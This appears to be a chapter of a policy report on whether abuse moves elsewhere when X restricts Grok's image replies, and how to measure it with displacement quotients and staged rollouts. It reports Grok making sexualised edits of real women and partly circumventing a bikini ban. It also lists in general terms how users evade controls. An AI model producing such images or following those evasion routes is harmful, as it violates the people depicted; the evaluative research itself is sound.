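**Warnings as entertainment.** If Grok posted its warning as a public reply, the requester would still get a response to show off, and others might compete to provoke the strangest warning. The warning would also draw attention to the photograph. Nobody seems to have studied this, but in the reThink evaluation, some users typed messages apparently just to see how the chatbot would respond, and treated its clumsy answers as a joke. Others contacted the helpline only to waste the staff's time. X can avoid giving requesters an audience by showing the warning only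 to them, before the reply that tags Grok appears in the thread.

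## Forecasting displacement: whether misuse moves elsewhere

A user who meets a warning, a refusal or a paywall on X can give up or make the same picture in another app. If every such user switched apps, X would host fewer abusive images, but the people in the photographs would be little better off. Critics have raised this objection, known as displacement, against situational crime prevention since the 1970s.

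Displacement does happen. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) acknowledges that British thieves took more old cars after steering locks became standard on new ones in 1971, and that street robberies rose after police acted against muggers in the New York subway. A designer needs to estimate how much misuse will move, where it will go and how much harm it will do there.

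### Six forms of displacement

Criminologists usually list five forms of displacement, in which an offender changes the place, time, target, method or type of offence. Some add a sixth, in which new offenders replace those who stop. In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, Guerette (2009) calls this replacement rather than displacement, but an operator that suspends users should look for it too.

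| Form | Generative AI example | How often evaluators found it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | A user refused in a public thread makes the picture in Grok's separate app | 23% of 272 checks |
| Temporal | A user waits until a daily limit resets or fewer moderators are working | 36% of 31 checks |
| Target | A filter protects celebrities, so users edit photographs of classmates | 33% of 80 checks |
| Tactical | Users replace one blunt request with several milder ones | 22% of 49 checks |
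| Offence | A user who can't sexualise an opponent's photograph sends threats instead | 26% of 140 checks |
| Offender | New users take over from those the operator suspended | Not counted |

### What reviews of physical crime found

The percentages in the table come from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), a review of 102 evaluations of situational prevention. Evaluators checked for side effects 574 times, and observed displacement in 26% of these checks and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in 27%. Thirteen studies had enough data to calculate the weighted displacement quotient, a ratio that compares movement to nearby areas with the original reduction. When crime moved in those studies, the increase nearby was on average smaller than the reduction.

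Diffusion can occur because offenders rarely know exactly what a measure covers. When X put Grok's public image replies behind a paywall, some journalists reported that the paywall covered every way of using Grok on X. A user who believed them might not have looked for the ways that were still free.

Later reviews of other kinds of crime control reached similar conclusions. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covers 44 studies of policing concentrated on particular places. Across the 16 with enough data to combine, crime fell in the target areas, any increases nearby were not statistically significant, and diffusion of benefits was more likely than displacement.

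Offenders might travel further than the next street, so *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covered measures in medium-sized and large areas. It identified 43 studies and combined the results of 20. Crime fell significantly where the measures applied, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

These reviews undermine the claim that displacement is inevitable, but they don't give X a percentage to use as a forecast. The 26% is the share of checks that found some displacement, not the share of crimes that moved.

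The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that only 102 of the more than 200 underlying evaluations looked for side effects. Many of those 102 had designs too weak for a confident answer, so the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement. Temporal displacement was the type evaluators looked for least often, but they found it most often when they looked.

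Nearly half the checks for displacement concerned movement between places, and most evaluators examined nearby areas. As Guerette notes, offenders may move to areas the data don't cover or switch to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, so the reviews may understate displacement.

Distance is also a different kind of obstacle online. A burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar street and learn its exits, while someone looking for another image tool may need only a search engine. They still have to learn that the tool exists, trust it and perhaps pay for it, but these obstacles are smaller than most of the ones in studies of physical crime.

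### Safer gas and motorcycle helmets

In the British gas case, domestic gas accounted for about half of suicides in England and Wales in 1958 and almost none by 1977. Total suicides fell by 35%, which would not have happened if everyone had switched to another method.

Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides by methods other than gas closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. A rise in those suicides may therefore reflect unemployment rather than people switching from gas, although two series that both rise over decades can correlate without one causing the other.

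National totals can also mislead in the other direction. Suicide rates rose in Scotland and the Netherlands around the time their gas became safer. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, examined whether people there had switched to other methods or whether a general rise in suicide had hidden a benefit from the safer gas.

The motorcycle case is closer to opportunistic misuse of an image model. West Germany required helmets on faster motorcycles from 1976 and extended the rule in 1978, but thefts didn't fall until police gained the power to impose on-the-spot fines in August 1980. By 1986, the theft rate was less than 40% of its 1980 level. The law was intended to protect riders, but it also made a thief without a helmet more likely to attract attention.

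Mayhew and colleagues reasoned that people who stole motorcycles to sell would bring a helmet, but that joyriders and people who wanted a lift home often would not have one with them. Those thieves were most likely to steal cars or bicycles instead, so the researchers checked both. There were about 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts in 1986 than in 1980, but only about 6,000 more car thefts, an increase similar to the one before the fines. Bicycle thefts rose sharply at first but ended the period more than 50,000 below their starting level, although changes in insurance and better locks complicate that comparison.

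The researchers explain the result using what Cornish and Clarke called "choice structuring properties", which are the skills, time, risks and rewards that make offences more or less alike. A car offers a joyrider a different kind of excitement and may take more skill to steal. A bicycle is easier to steal but a poor way to show off. Offenders are likely to switch only if another offence serves the same purpose without much more effort or risk.

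### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

The most relevant online study, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, seems to support the critics. It examines two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, making its enactment almost certain. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, a major site for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn.

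The researchers counted weekly activity on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They named 4chan, an anonymous message board, but called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. On each forum, they compared sections associated with synthetic sexual images with sections for other pornography.

The researchers used synthetic control. For each section of interest, they computed the weighted mix of comparison sections that best matched its activity before the House vote, then used that mix to estimate what would have happened without the two events. To judge whether a gap between actual and estimated activity was unusual, they repeated the analysis on each comparison section as if it had been affected, and ranked the results.

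| Section | Measure | Average weekly difference from estimate | Rank by size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
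| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Five of the seven measures rose clearly above the estimate, and chance could explain the other two. The 4chan result can't meet the usual 5% significance threshold, because the probability of ranking first among ten sections by chance is 10%.

The 4chan section mostly consists of people asking others to make images for them. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts and classified 86.1% as requests for nonconsensual synthetic sexual images. Posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

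Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms and did not reduce it. They have good evidence that activity on these forums didn't fall, but much weaker evidence that it came from somewhere else.

Activity on Website A began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, weeks before the House vote and the closure. Users may have anticipated the law, but they had much less reason to expect a service provider to drop MrDeepfakes. When the researchers moved the starting date to 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap in posts rose only slightly, to 763 a week. They acknowledge they can't separate the effects of the two laws. On 4chan, an outage from 14 to 25 April ended three days before the vote. The comparison boards had the same outage but may have recovered differently.

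MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in total, or about 130 a week over its seven years, according to an earlier study that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. The increase on Website A alone was more than five times that rate. Former MrDeepfakes contributors therefore probably account for only part of the increase, although the site may have been busier near the end, and people who had only watched there may have started posting elsewhere.

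*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI nudification on 4chan, notes that MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities as targets. If its users had moved to Website B, one might expect more posts there tagged "celebrities" or "fakes", but neither category grew significantly. The requests on 4chan mostly concerned private individuals, whom MrDeepfakes didn't allow. Website A is a better match because it requires targets to have some degree of fame, but activity there started rising too early for users moving from MrDeepfakes to be the cause.

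If image generators improved or public interest in them grew that spring, the AI sections would have grown faster than the comparison sections even without a new law, because the comparison sections mostly contain ordinary pornography. The synthetic control removes trends that all the sections share, but not a trend specific to AI. Website B's "AI-generated" tag can also cover pictures of invented people, so growth under that tag isn't necessarily growth in abuse.

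The researchers saw no evidence that any of the forums were removing this material. The Act's duty to remove images on request didn't apply until May 2026, more than seven months after their data ended, and Website A had no formal process for removal requests. The study therefore shows how users responded to the prospect of a law and the loss of one site when posting on the other sites was still about as easy as before.

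None of this rules out displacement. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research reporting that MrDeepfakes itself launched a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. But they didn't follow users between sites, so they can't show how many of the new contributors came from MrDeepfakes.

### Police action against DDoS-for-hire sites

Researchers have better measurements of what happens when police close illegal online services such as booters. These websites sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic to knock it offline. Booters sell to people with little technical skill, and subscriptions start at a few dollars a month.

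In December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police and recorded visits to the seized domains. They also used conversations among users and operators, and four sets of attack data.

Of the 48 services, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. The reopened sites attracted 80–90% less traffic than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but recovered within about six weeks. The first wave of seizures came just before Christmas, when attacks often decline anyway, so the seizures may have had even less effect than these figures suggest.

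A second wave of takedowns in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of which police had already seized once. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks barely changed. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators.

The visitor data show that some customers could easily move to another site. About a quarter of the internet addresses that reached a seized site also visited at least one other seized site, although an address isn't the same as a person and the researchers couldn't see every site people tried. The two largest booters, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both waves, and smaller ones opened to replace those that closed.

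Booter operators also helped their customers move by announcing new addresses on Telegram and adding free days to subscriptions. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that three days after a similar operation in 2018, one seized service was among the world's million most popular websites under a new address. Customers could still use their old passwords. A company that sells nudification tools has the same incentive to keep its customers.

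### Who moves, and what the alternative costs

The physical and online results conflict less than they seem to, because the offenders had different alternatives. West German joyriders lost an easy target, and the other options took more skill or were less fun. People on the deepfake forums had already sought out a deepfake forum, and other large ones were open to them. Booter customers had an account, a habit and often a seller who would tell them where to go next.

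Guerette names three things that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with alternatives and other opportunities. He warns that much of this theory is untested. Even people who already commit crimes don't always look for another chance. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in 1984, 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them.

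Whether misuse moves elsewhere depends as much on its purpose as on the user's persistence. Someone who wants a picture to keep can use a private image tool instead, but someone who wants to humiliate a person in a thread would then have to return to post the picture there. Someone who asked in anger may calm down before finding another tool.

The alternatives also differ in what they cost.

**The same company's other surfaces** are usually the easiest to find, because the user may already have an account and know the product. X's restrictions left Grok's private chat, website and app more permissive than its public replies. In *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in June that users could still make such images with Grok. The company can make these surfaces harder to misuse without anyone else's cooperation.

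Nudification services require little or no skill and only a single photograph. Mantzarlis (2025) estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the business might be worth up to $36 million a year. In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project reported in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 apps that could undress people in photographs or put them in explicit videos.

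The group says those apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, but these totals are a poor measure of demand for nudification. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) includes Grok among the apps, and most people use Grok for other things.

App stores can make these services harder to reach. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple removed several in July 2026 after legal action. But the Tech Transparency Project found that removed apps still worked on phones that already had them. Suppliers have also disguised their products. *A hidden network of nudifying tools* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes an investigation that found explicit generators behind hundreds of apps that looked like pet photo editors or language tutors. A disguise helps an app get past reviewers but may also make it harder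 for casual users to find.

Running an open-weight model at home requires suitable hardware and some technical knowledge, so it will appeal mainly to committed offenders and people who make images for others. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes communities that share instructions and models adapted for nudification. Hosting sites can remove these models, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

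Someone who can't use any of these tools can ask a stranger to make the picture, as users do on 4chan. This takes almost no skill and is sometimes free, but the person asking has to find the forum and share the photograph.

The difficulty of moving elsewhere can change quickly. *It Takes a Forum* notes that activity on technical forums rose sharply after press coverage of DeepNude, an early nudification tool. Publicity about a new restriction could have the same effect if it names the alternatives.

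### A procedure for forecasting displacement

An operator can forecast displacement before it introduces a control. Suppose X plans to stop Grok from posting edited photographs of real people in public threads.

1. **Separate the purposes.** Divide the known cases into public humiliation, joining in with a joke, private sexual use and making images for money. Some cases will fit more than one group.
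2. **Estimate persistence.** Look at how many users asked once, how many came back and what they did after a refusal. A user who asked only once may still be determined, so these records are a rough guide.
3. **List the alternatives for each purpose.** Include private chat, the separate app and website, the API, rival chatbots, nudification services, open-weight models and people who take requests.
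4. **Find out what each alternative costs.** Record the time, price, skill and risk involved, and whether the result serves the same purpose. Testers can use pictures of invented adults, or of staff who have agreed, and stop as soon as they know whether a tool would comply.
5. **Close the cheapest routes the operator owns.** A rule for public threads should start on the same day in private chat and the app if those would produce the same picture.
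6. **Write down a range, with a date for checking it.** Say how many people and how many cases should move, where they should go and what result would prove the forecast wrong.
7. **Repeat the test.** A new app, a price cut or an app store ban can make an old forecast useless within weeks.

The cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed can illustrate the sixth step. Assume that 10–30% of the users who appeared once would move elsewhere, compared with 50–90% of those who appeared more than once, and that users who move make as many abusive pictures as before. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them.

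| Users | People | Cases | People who move | Cases that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared once | 669 | 669 | 67–201 | 67–201 |
| Appeared more than once | 170 | 857 | 85–153 | 429–771 |
| All | 839 | 1,526 | 152–354 (18–42%) | 496–972 (32–64%) |

Under these assumptions, most people would stop, but as many as 64% of the cases could move elsewhere because a small group makes so many requests. An operator that counts only users would underestimate displacement.

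The range is wide, but it can still inform a decision. If the operator finds that its own app is the easiest alternative for nearly everyone, closing that route should lower both ends of the range. If most repeat users already have accounts with nudification services, the upper end is more realistic. The forecast should also allow for diffusion. With no edited pictures in the feed, fewer people may get the idea, and some of those who don't would otherwise have used another tool.

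### When moving into private reduces harm

Displacement can leave people better off even when much of the misuse continues. Criminologists call displacement benign when the displaced offence does less harm than the original, and malign when it does more.

If users move to private chat, their requests no longer have an audience or set an example for others, and many users will probably keep the picture to themselves. Someone has still sexualised the target without her consent, and she may be distressed if she finds out, but she is less likely to be publicly humiliated.

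If 32% of cases moved elsewhere, each would have to do about three times as much harm, on average, as a case in a public thread to cancel the benefit. If 64% moved, each would have to do about 1.6 times as much. Nobody can measure harm that precisely, but to do the calculation, an operator has to state what it expects.

Displaced cases could be worse in several ways. A nudification service may produce full nudity where Grok's public account would have produced a bikini image. A picture that circulates in a school group chat can reach everyone whose opinion matters to the target, while she has no way to see or report it. A blackmailer doesn't need a public audience. Paying nudification services also helps them advertise to new users.

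Private misuse is harder to detect, especially if the user runs an open-weight model at home, where no operator keeps records. A fall in public cases could therefore look like a success while the worst cases continue undetected.

If the operator keeps its own private chat permissive, displacement becomes likely because people who would have stopped at the first refusal have an easy alternative. The operator might argue that it is better to keep people who misuse the tool where it can see them than to drive them to a nudification service. That could be true of the most committed users.

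## Measuring whether a control worked

A forecast of displacement is useful only if someone checks it after the control takes effect. The operator needs to know whether abuse fell, whether the control caused the fall, and how much of the abuse moved elsewhere.

### Why 65% and 3% don't show a fall

The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified 65% of Grok's images as sexualised during the surge, before X's restrictions. Fontana and colleagues found abuse in about 3% of image conversations after the restrictions. The two teams counted different things, so these figures don't show that X cut the abuse by 95%.

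| | The 65% figure | The 3% figure |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | A photorealistic sexualised picture, including any picture of a person in swimwear | An explicit request for sexualised imagery of a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
| Share of what | Images | Conversations in which Grok made an image |
| Did the researchers see the request? | No | Yes |
| Pictures of invented people | Included | Excluded |
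| Dates | 29 December to 8 January | 19 February to 27 March |

A picture of an invented woman on a beach would count toward the 65% but not the 3%. An edit that exaggerated the body of a fully clothed colleague might count only toward the 3%.

An estimate can change a great deal with the definition used, even when the abuse stays the same. Conger and colleagues put the sexualised share at 41% for a week within the same surge. The two estimates differ by 24 percentage points partly because Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and estimated cautiously, not because of any control.

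Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and nobody can apply their definition to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample without the requests. Bouchaud's collection from late December includes both posts and images. If researchers can still match the posts to the images, they could classify them using Fontana and colleagues' definition and get a rough baseline.

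### Share and volume

Even with a fixed definition, the share of images that are abusive can rise while the number of abusive images falls. This invented example starts with 100,000 images a week:

| | All images | Abusive images | Abusive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
| After a paywall that mostly deters harmless users | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% |
| After a popular new feature and no control | 400,000 | 6,000 | 1.5% |

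The paywall doubles the share of images that are abusive, but it prevents 1,800 abusive images a week. Twice as many people may be harmed after the new feature launches, even though it halves that share. An operator that published only the share could present the new feature as a safety improvement.

Something similar may have happened on X. By Genevieve Oh's counts, the sexualised share of Grok's images fell by less than a third after the paywall, while the hourly number fell by more than three-quarters.

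Some samples can measure only the share of conversations that are abusive. Fontana and colleagues limited themselves to about 3,000 data requests a day, which returned roughly 60,000 conversations. They would have collected about that many however much people used Grok, so their daily count of cases can't show whether the total volume of abuse on X changed.

### Planning the evaluation

Suppose X decides that Grok will send edited photographs of real people only to the requester instead of posting them in the thread. X should settle these seven points before it turns the control on.

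1. Fix the definition. Two reviewers should usually agree when they apply it to the same case. It should describe the abuse rather than repeat the control's own rule. After X banned bikini edits, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for them but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A count of bikini pictures alone would have made the ban look almost completely successful.

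2. Choose the denominator. Cases per image request show how well a filter is working, while cases per active user show how common the behaviour is. X should publish the raw number alongside either rate, because it comes closest to showing how many people were harmed.

3. Record a baseline. Grok's account posted about 35,000 images a day in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and about 490,000 a day in the next nine. If a control had brought the figure to 100,000, that would be an 80% fall from the surge but nearly three times the earlier level. A baseline should cover several ordinary weeks, and any surge should be shown separately. If X has kept its records, it can build a baseline afterwards by running the same classifier on old and new requests.

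4. Name the surfaces where misuse might move. For this control, the likeliest are Grok's private chat, app and website. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends choosing destinations that offenders have a clear reason to use, that are similar in size to the treated area, and that no other intervention is affecting. Size matters because 120 extra cases are obvious on a surface that normally has 200, but impossible to notice at a service whose weekly total varies by thousands.

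5. Pick a comparison series. This shows what would probably have happened without the control. It should have followed the same trend as the treated surface beforehand, and the control must not affect it. Harmless edits by Grok would be a poor choice for this test, because private delivery changes those too.

6. Stage the rollout. X could introduce the control in a few randomly chosen countries, then add others every two weeks. The countries still waiting provide the comparison series. Random assignment of individual users would work less well in public threads, because users without the control would also see fewer abusive pictures and might copy fewer of them. That would make the control look weaker than it is.

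7. Set a stopping rule. For example, X might extend the control everywhere if cases fall by at least 30% after four weeks, and end the test early if severe cases rise sharply in private chat. Without a rule, staff may keep checking and stop when the numbers look good. Someone who checks a useless control five times, each time at the usual 5% significance level, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect.

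The moral objection to a staged rollout is that it leaves people in the later countries unprotected in the meantime. That may be acceptable for a new warning or a rate limit whose benefit is uncertain. It is much harder to defend for a basic refusal to undress people in photographs. X should introduce that refusal everywhere at once, even though this makes its effect harder to measure.

Grouping by country is also imperfect because the requester and the target may be in different countries, which is also a problem for X's geoblock. X should therefore assign and count cases by the requester's country, and separately record where targets seem to be.

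### The weighted displacement quotient

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced the weighted displacement quotient in 2003, in a study of 21 burglary prevention schemes in northern England. It compares the change on a surface where abuse might have moved with the change on the surface that received the control. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, give the formula:

Quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

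A is the number of cases on the treated surface, B the number at the likely destination and C the number in the comparison series. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the control. Dividing by C adjusts for any general rise or fall in abuse.

In an invented example, A is public threads in the countries with the new control, B is private chat in those same countries, and C is public threads in countries that don't have it yet. Weekly cases fall from 1,000 to 400 in A and rise from 200 to 320 in B, while C stays at 5,000.

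- B/C rises from 0.04 to 0.064, a change of +0.024.
- A/C falls from 0.20 to 0.08, a change of −0.12.
- The quotient is 0.024 ÷ −0.12 = −0.2.

Displacement therefore offset a fifth of the gain. The control prevented 600 cases in public threads, but 120 more appeared in private chat, for a net reduction of 480. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* calls this net reduction the total net effect. The total net effect is worth reporting with the quotient, because a quotient of −0.2 could also describe a control that prevented five cases and displaced one.

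If A and C stay the same but B changes by different amounts, the results are:

| Cases on B afterwards (200 before) | Quotient | Net cases prevented | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.17 | 700 | Abuse also fell in private chat |
| 200 | 0 | 600 | No sign of movement either way |
| 320 | −0.2 | 480 | Displacement offset a fifth of the gain |
| 800 | −1 | 0 | Displacement cancelled the gain |
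| 1,100 | −1.5 | −300 | There was more abuse than if X had done nothing |

A positive quotient suggests diffusion of benefits. A quotient above +1 means the destination improved by more than the treated surface. That can't happen in this example, because private chat had only 200 cases to begin with.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* gives a real example of a positive result from Lancashire, England. After a project in a neighbourhood of mostly rented homes, crime there fell from 207 incidents to 110. It also fell from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while it rose from 308 to 318 in a comparison area. The guide gives a weighted displacement quotient of 0.411, but these counts produce about 0.26. Either value indicates that the benefit spread to the surrounding area, and the guide's estimate of 131 crimes prevented is correct.

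**The quotient depends on the comparison series.** If C had risen from 5,000 to 6,000 in the invented example, abuse would have been growing by 20% generally. Private chat would have been expected to reach 240 cases without displacement, so only 80 of its 320 would be extra. The treated surface would have reached 1,200 without the control, so the control would have prevented 800, and the quotient would be −0.1 instead of −0.2. But if C rose because displaced users had moved there, this adjustment would make the control look better than it was.

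The choice of B also matters. Ratcliffe and Breen warn against drawing a ring of fixed width around a police operation, because it may include streets across a river where the offenders would never go. Defining B as "all other AI image tools" would similarly include many that refuse these requests. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, measured two rings around redeveloped public housing to see how far any effect reached. X could calculate one quotient for private chat and another for the separate app.

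### When the quotient is meaningless

The quotient makes sense only if abuse fell on the treated surface relative to the comparison series. Suppose A rises from 1,000 to 1,200, B rises from 200 to 260 and C doesn't change. The quotient is +0.3, which looks like diffusion, although abuse rose on both surfaces. An analyst should therefore first check that the denominator is clearly negative, because otherwise there is no clear gain for displacement to offset.

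The quotient is also unreliable when the gain is very small. If A falls from 1,000 to 990 and B rises from 200 to 220, both changes could easily be chance, yet the quotient is −2, which looks like a serious failure.

The formula gives no margin of error, and Cahill recommends treating its results as descriptive. If cases occur independently, the −0.2 in the main example could range from about −0.28 to −0.12 by chance alone. With a tenth as many cases in every series, the quotient would still be −0.2, but the range would be about −0.46 to +0.06, so X couldn't be sure that any cases had moved. The true ranges are probably wider because cases aren't independent. Nine users made a fifth of the requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, so a few people leaving could look like the effect of a control.

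### Weighting cases by harm

The basic quotient treats every case as equally harmful. If a displaced picture in private chat does half as much harm as one in a public thread, the quotient in the main example goes from −0.2 to −0.1. At three times the harm, the quotient is −0.6. At five times, displacement cancels the whole benefit, even though there are 480 fewer cases.

In *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, Wheeler (2020) explains how to weight offences by harm, using a related test he designed with Jerry Ratcliffe. The test adds and subtracts changes in the number of cases instead of dividing them, which makes the margin of error easier to calculate. The analyst estimates the change for each type of offence, then multiplies each estimate by its weight and adds the results.

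The margin of error has to reflect the weights too. Ten fewer cases with a weight of 10 and 25 fewer cases with a weight of 4 both remove 100 units of harm, but the estimate based on ten cases is less certain. Wheeler advises leaving out any offence with fewer than five cases in any area or period, however serious it is. For X, this means a handful of extremely serious cases needs individual investigation, because a large weight doesn't make an estimate from so few cases reliable.

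No set of weights is neutral. Wheeler mentions weights based on criminal sentences, police costs and public surveys. Criminal sentences would be a poor basis for weighting bikini edits, which are legal in many places. X could calculate the result under several sets of weights and show which conclusions change.

### Several changes at once

X introduced its paywall only five days before its limits on edits of real people, leaving less than a week of data on the paywall alone. Other safeguards and fading interest may also have reduced the number of images, so nobody outside X can attribute the fall to any particular control.

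An operator with more time can test two controls together by dividing countries at random into four groups. One group gets neither control, one gets only the paywall, one gets only the content limits, and one gets both. This shows what each control does alone and whether the second adds anything once the first is in place. The test needs many countries or cases, because each group contains only a quarter of them.

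During a surge in abuse, it would be wrong to delay a useful control to get a cleaner experiment. X could introduce all the controls at once and test the less important ones later. For example, it could remove the paywall in some countries while keeping the content limits everywhere, and see whether abuse returns.

### What outsiders can't see

Outside researchers can often measure A but not B. In the main example, they would see public cases fall by 600 but could not tell whether private chat had gained 120 cases or 1,200. They can send test requests to a private chatbot, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok, but that shows what the tool allows, not how many people use it that way.

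Outsiders also miss public pictures that somebody has already deleted. If moderators start removing abusive pictures faster, a researcher who checks once a day may record fewer of them, even though Grok produces just as many and the targets still see some. The operator can avoid this by counting pictures when Grok makes them.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, eligible researchers can request public data from very large platforms, and regulators can authorise vetted researchers to study the platforms' internal data. X has obstructed requests for public data. Marsh writes that when AlgorithmWatch applied in June 2025 to study nudification tools, X replied that the project didn't relate to the risks covered by the Act, the same wording it had used to reject many other applications. AlgorithmWatch complained and got no answer. Apple and Google provided app store data fairly easily, while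 Meta attached burdensome conditions.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules, including those on researcher access. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas. It also decided that platforms can't use contract terms to ban eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public data. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that Musk is trying to overturn the fine and that the US government has said it will join his case.

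X has since promised to screen applications faster, provide public data free and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping it. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months from July to do this, and an independent audit will follow. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the plan insufficient, particularly the audit. The deadline is in January 2027, so it is too early to know whether a team like Fontana's could get the data without setting up ten accounts of its own.

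Better access to public posts still wouldn't reveal displacement into private chat, but giving vetted researchers access to internal data might. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the rules for that access, and its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports a May 2026 meeting with platforms to help launch the first requests. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August, so the Act's stricter rules now apply to a service that people mostly use in private. Weekly counts, plus a small sample of conversations with names removed to check the classifications, would usually be enough to measure displacement, so researchers shouldn't need to read identifiable conversations.

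### What an operator should publish

Outsiders could check most claims about a control if the operator regularly published:

- its definition of abuse, with the date and effect of any change to it;
- weekly numbers of image requests, refusals, completed images and confirmed cases, separately for public replies, private chat, the app, the website and the API;
- the number of accounts responsible, and how many of them had done it before;
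- how often its classifier was wrong in a random sample that people checked, including requests it had not flagged;
- how many people saw each abusive picture before removal, and how long removal took;
- a dated log of every control, feature launch and rule change, including unannounced ones;
- its forecast of displacement and the result, even if the control failed.

The separate figures for each surface are the most important addition, because a single total can't show whether misuse moved from one surface to another. They also prevent an operator from leaving out an inconvenient product. Vergnolle argues that risk reports have limited value if platforms can choose which services to include, and asks the Commission to make clear that platforms can't exclude integrated services, as X excluded Grok.

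Readers can't check a platform's risk rating without case counts. To test X's "low risk" rating for child sexual abuse material, they would need to know how many cases X found, where it looked and how many it probably missed. Staffing figures would also help. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Operators should not publish the wording of requests that got past their safeguards or any details that could identify a target, but they could give both to an auditor. A short delay before publishing figures for each surface also seems reasonable, since a table showing that one app refuses far fewer requests than the others would lead abusers to it. The operator should use the delay to fix that app.
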